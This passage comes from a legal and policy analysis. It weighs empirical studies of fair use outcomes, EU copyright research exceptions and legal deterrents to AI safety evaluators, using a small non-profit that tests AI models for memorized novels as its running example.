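| Summary judgment, both sides asked | 165 | 46.7% | 41.2% |
| Trial before a judge | 77 | 35.1% | 59.8% |

The 71.8 percent figure may overstate defendants' chances, because they choose whether to ask for summary judgment and those with weak cases probably ask less often. The low success rates for injunctions and trials may understate their chances, because Beebe suggests that some defendants add a hopeless fair use defense when doing so costs little. Among final opinions from those two stages that devoted at least 40 percent of their words to fair use, the success rate rose to 45 percent.

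Beebe's counts do not support fair use's reputation for instability. Appeals courts reversed the lower court in 31.3 percent of their fair use decisions, and judges dissented in 11.3 percent of all the appeals decisions. Neither rate is unusual for federal civil cases. When Beebe counted only the last opinion in each case, he found no significant difference between regions. He also found no link between the results and the judges' political leanings. However, male judges found fair use in 43.1 percent of opinions and female judges in 28.2 percent, a gap he could not explain.

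Market harm, the fourth fair use factor, correlated most strongly with the overall result. Only 21.6 percent of the opinions studied relied on the statute's list of example purposes, so an evaluator should not expect to win just because that list includes "research."

However, the correlations between factors and results are less useful for prediction than they look, because judges write their findings on each factor in the same opinion as the result and may adjust one to fit the other. The first and fourth factors came out the same way in 72.5 percent of opinions. An evaluator who knows that market harm usually matters most still has to guess how a judge will see the market for test passages.

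### Predicting a result from facts known in advance

Sag (2012), in *Predicting Fair Use*, avoided this problem by testing characteristics of a use that both sides could see before trial. The study covered more than 280 cases that federal trial courts decided between January 1978 and May 2011. Several of its results bear on the Boston non-profit's memorization test:

- Transformative use was a robust predictor of success. The non-profit has a good argument that its test qualifies.
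- Copying only part of a work also helped, though less. The non-profit copies whole novels, but Sag found many strong cases in which the defendant had copied the entire work, including search engines and software that detects plagiarism. Such software checks one text for passages from another, much as a memorization test does.
- Commercial use in general did not reduce the chance of success. Sag distinguishes it from direct commercial use of the owner's work. A company that sells audit reports can therefore take some comfort, though less if it also sells the copied passages.
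- Small or poor defendants had no advantage, and in some tests they did worse. The non-profit should not count on sympathy for a group of three people.

Sag concludes that fair use is more rational and consistent than critics assume, but that consistency does not mean defendants usually win. Travis notes in *Reliable Sources*, a 2026 conference paper, that the average success rate in Sag's cases was almost exactly 40 percent, and about 47 percent for defendants who made no direct commercial use of the work.

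Both sets of cases also end before *Warhol* and the rulings on AI training. Travis looked for a more recent shift against fair use by counting how often courts cited six points of law from earlier Supreme Court cases. The sample had 275 cases from before 2017 and 275 from 2017 through 2024. Citations of the three points that tend to hurt a fair use defense rose 46 percent, from 133 to 194, while citations of the three that tend to help rose 36 percent, from 70 to 95.

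Travis presents this as evidence of decline and links it to public alarm about "fake news". The figures don't support either claim well. The helpful points made up 34 percent of the citations in the earlier period and 33 percent in the later one, and Travis did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Travis also counted citations rather than wins, and a court can cite a helpful rule and still rule against the defendant.

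### Why court records cannot show how safe research is

Most people who copy works for research never face the owner in court, and those who do are not typical. A 40 percent success rate for defendants therefore does not mean that an evaluator who copies novels has a 60 percent chance of losing a lawsuit.

Suppose 1,000 research groups copy books for analysis in one year. Publishers sue five of them, and three of the groups lose. Groups lose 60 percent of the court cases, but 997 of the 1,000 do not lose a case that year. Now suppose another 500 groups dropped their plans because they feared a lawsuit. The court record would be the same, although the law would have stopped far more research than the three defeats did.

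Settlements distort the sample further. When both sides can predict the result, they have good reason to settle and save legal fees, so the cases that reach an opinion probably include a disproportionate share of difficult ones. This makes fair use look less predictable than it is in everyday use. Hopeless defenses that cost little to plead also distort the sample by lowering the success rate.

The total number of opinions is also small. Lerner, Hartman and Wilcher, from a University of California, Irvine clinic that advises independent filmmakers, identified 72 fair use opinions from January 2019 to late February 2021, or fewer than three a month nationwide. In Beebe's data, 14 of the 27 trial court opinions from 2019 concerned copied photographs. An average drawn largely from such disputes is a poor guide to how a judge would treat a test of an AI model.

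The non-profit can still use the counts to check what lawyers and publishers tell it, but not to decide whether to start the project. Sag's results are evidence against any claim by a lawyer that fair use rulings are unpredictable. The same study found that some of the strongest defenses involved complete copies, which contradicts any claim by a publisher that copying a whole book is always unfair.

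### Consistency across the EU

The closed list should make results easier to predict, at least within one country. Testing that would require a European equivalent of Beebe's count, with decisions from many member states coded in the same way. The evidence on how evenly the exceptions work comes from legal analysis instead.

Senftleben and colleagues describe the EU's research exceptions as fragmented and overly restrictive. They also find that the three-step test creates legal uncertainty and that the rules on lawful access are opaque. The contrast between Germany's percentage limits and Ireland's fair dealing supports these informed readings of the law, but the readings do not show how often courts in two countries would reach different results on the same facts.

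Several projects measure the laws themselves. *Research Exceptions in Comparative Copyright* (Fiil-Flynn, Schirru and colleagues, 2022) classifies the world's copyright laws by whether their research exceptions are open enough for academic text and data mining. It considers both copying works and communicating them to others, which matters to a non-profit that wants to run a test and share the test set.

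*Measuring Change in Copyright Exceptions for Text and Data Mining*, by Palmedo, Imran and colleagues, tracks these exceptions over time in WIPO member countries. Most countries allow some research uses without permission, but most also limit who may copy, what they may copy or what they may do with it. High-income countries tend to be more permissive, and have become slightly more so over two decades. Former British colonies with fair dealing are also comparatively permissive, but on average have become less so as they amended their laws.

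A generous statute may still be hard to use if judges read it narrowly or its meaning is unclear. An evaluator in Berlin can therefore start with a classification of German law, but also needs a record of court decisions. Courts have only begun to build that record for AI, in cases such as *Kneschke v. LAION*.

### Whether permissive laws go with more research

#### Data mining in 42 economies

In a preliminary 2015 paper, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé asked whether academics do less data mining where they need the copyright owner's consent. They took the 15 largest EU economies and 27 other large ones, searched a database of journal articles for the exact phrase "data mining", and found 18,441 articles from 1993 to 2014. They then calculated the number of data mining articles per 1,000 research articles for each country and year.

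They then sorted each country's law by whether academics with lawful access to a work could mine it without asking:

| Mining without consent | Examples | Country-years | Data mining articles per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Most EU countries | 528 | 0.54 |
| Probably not allowed | Most fair dealing countries | 162 | 0.67 |
| Probably allowed | United States; Israel from 2008 | 71 | 1.64 |
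| Allowed | Japan from 2010; United Kingdom in 2014 | 6 | 0.60 |

The gap remained after controlling for national income, population, the rule of law and total research output. With these controls, countries where mining was probably allowed had about 1.5 more data mining articles per 1,000 than countries where it was not. That difference is roughly twice the average for the whole sample.

In *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, a fuller version of their earlier study, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021) also controlled for broadband access and used what they call quasi-experimental designs. They again found less data mining where researchers needed consent, and concluded that the market for licensing data to academic miners was failing.

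This study is the best evidence that copyright law affects how much research people do, but three of its features limit what an evaluator can conclude from it.

The study's most important limitation is that it compares flexible law with the absence of a suitable exception. The countries in the "probably allowed" group mostly had fair use or a similarly flexible rule, while most of the EU had no exception that clearly covered mining. The study cannot compare fair use with a closed list that contains a good exception, because the six country-years in the "allowed" group are too few for statistical analysis. The data also end five years before the EU adopted its mandatory TDM exceptions. Germany would probably be in the "allowed" group today.

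Countries also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, and they mention academic culture, the age of a country's researchers and targeted funding for data mining. The 2015 model gives every country its own baseline, but assumes that these baselines are unrelated to copyright law. That assumption is doubtful. The United States, Israel and Taiwan, all in the permissive group for some or all of the period, also have strong computer industries, and their universities might have published more on data mining under any copyright law.

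The measure of research is narrow too. It relies on a search for one English phrase, which misses articles that describe the same work in other words. It also excludes conference papers, a major form of publication in computer science.

As further evidence that copyright is the cause, Handke and colleagues report less data mining in countries with a stronger rule of law. They suggest that strict copyright discourages research more where people obey it. If so, the rule of law should matter much less in countries that permit mining, but the 2015 figures do not clearly show this. A one-point rise in the rule of law index was associated with 0.64 fewer data mining articles per 1,000 where mining was not allowed, and about 0.60 fewer where it was probably allowed. The estimate for permissive countries is imprecise, but the similarity suggests that something besides copyright enforcement may be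 involved.

#### Openness scores for 21 countries

*Measuring the Impact of Copyright Balance*, a study from a research program at American University, used a broader measure. Copyright experts in 21 countries described how their law had treated twenty kinds of permitted use in each year from 1970 to 2016, including whether the law was open to any purpose, work and user for each kind. The researchers converted the answers into an openness score from 0 to 3 and compared it with economic results.

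They report that scholars in countries with more open laws produced more publications and more high-quality ones, and that companies in several technology industries earned more. They found no sign that openness harmed industries that depend on copyright protection. Revenue was higher in those industries too.

That last result is a reason for caution about the others. In the regressions, a one-point rise in openness was associated with revenue about 65 percent higher at software publishers and more than thirteen times as high at music publishers. The music figure is implausibly large for an effect of broader copyright exceptions. The score more likely reflects something else that open countries have in common, even after the study's controls for population and income per person. The researchers did not try to explain the result and claimed only that openness did no harm.

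The experts came from a network that studies the value of user rights, but law students checked their citations and the researchers published the answers. Intellectual Property Watch's *The User Rights Database* (2017) lists the funders as Canada's International Development Research Centre and Google, which gave an unrestricted gift. Google has often relied on fair use in court. Another group should repeat the coding before anyone relies on small differences between countries, although these ties don't show that the scores are wrong.

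#### Research exceptions and later publications

*The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output* (Palmedo, 2017) focuses on research exceptions and on health and science publications. It finds that scientists in countries that adopted more robust exceptions published more papers and books in the following years.

Because the law changed before the extra papers appeared, this evidence is more persuasive than a simple comparison of countries with open and closed exceptions. But a government that broadens its research exception may also be spending more on laboratories, and that spending could explain the increase.

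Palmedo's results on poorer countries also changed between versions. Palmedo expected exceptions to matter more in the Global South, but the data in an earlier draft did not support this. The later version reports a stronger relationship in lower-income countries. Both versions found that exceptions were associated with more publications, so that result looks steadier than the one about poorer countries.

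Together, the studies make it plausible that permissive copyright law leads to more research, but they do not establish how large the effect is. None of them measures AI safety testing, and most of their data would not include a three-person non-profit that posts reports on its own website.

### What deters AI evaluators

The most direct account of deterrence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who described several effects on research:

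- Many researchers wait for someone else to try a new kind of test, then stay within the limits that person observed.
- Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to repeat and delays public warnings.
- Researchers may choose milder subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images.
- People with connections at a company seem more likely to get into its research access program.

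The account draws on informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so it shows that these concerns exist but not how common they are. The paper also argues for safe harbors, which gave its authors a reason to collect examples of harm. Their experience is still valuable because few other people had done as much of this testing.

The account suspensions are firmer evidence than predictions because they actually happened. Reid Southen, the artist who lost his Midjourney accounts, co-wrote the paper and had been working with the scientist Gary Marcus. Their research was about copyright, but no copyright exception would have restored his access.

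Evaluators' fears fall under different laws, and the evidence for each is of a different quality:

| Fear | Evidence | Would a broader copyright exception help? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an account | Documented suspensions | No |
| A lawsuit over the terms of service | Researchers' own accounts | Rarely |
| A claim for breaking a digital lock | General statements to the U.S. Copyright Office, without an example of an abandoned project | Not unless it also covered circumvention |
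| A copyright lawsuit | Studies of academic data mining | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues write that auditors fear suspension and lawsuits for violating the terms of service. They do not list copyright claims by novelists or publishers among these fears, which fits the testing they discuss, since it mostly involves sending prompts to hosted models. Evaluators who copy hundreds of books might worry about copyright claims.

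Academics who mine books and films are a closer comparison for that work. Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining Report* (2024) draws on interviews with about 40 American scholars and library staff about working under current law. Authors Alliance has an interest in the subject, since it led the campaign for the exemptions that let university researchers bypass the digital locks on e-books and DVDs. Its interviewees also had support from university libraries, which the Boston non-profit lacks.

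#### What a small number of lawsuits would show

Henderson and Lemley said in late 2024 that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. If lawsuits against honest testers are rare, an evaluator's chance of having to pay for one is probably low, at least for the kinds of tests people already carry out.

Lawsuits could be rare even if the law restricts evaluators' work. A provider that can quickly close an evaluator's account has little need to sue. It can also send a private warning, which may end a project without leaving a public record. And if the threat of liability deters evaluators from running the tests most likely to provoke lawsuits, the number of lawsuits will stay low.

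AI safety testers may face problems already seen in older fields. Longpre and colleagues point out that social media researchers have reported cease-and-desist letters, suspended accounts and general fears of liability, and that academics in computer security have faced legal threats and lawsuits. AI providers have even more control over access than social media companies, because prominent models usually require an account and their answers are not publicly visible.

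A better measure of deterrence would start with projects instead of lawsuits. Researchers could ask evaluators which tests they planned, which they changed or dropped, and whether the reason was a contract, a digital lock, copyright or something unrelated to law, such as money. They would also need to ask people who left the field, since a survey of active evaluators would miss anyone who left because of the legal risk.

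### The missing comparison

The counts of court decisions and the cross-country studies both indicate that copying works in order to analyze them does comparatively well under flexible law. The evidence from evaluators mostly concerns a different obstacle, the provider's control over accounts.

None of these studies compares evaluators under fair use with evaluators under the EU's current exceptions. A useful study would follow similar projects under both regimes, including projects by universities, non-profits and commercial auditors. It would separate tests of hosted models from tests that copy books, which copyright law can affect much more. It would also record how long each project waited for legal advice and what it left out of its published results.

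Member states enacted the 2019 directive's mining exceptions at different times, so researchers could also check whether the amount of mining in each country changed afterwards. They could compare universities, which can mine books despite an opt-out, with commercial auditors, which cannot. If the universities' work grew faster after the change, and nothing similar happened in countries that had not yet changed their laws, the exception would be a more convincing cause than national wealth or a strong computer industry.
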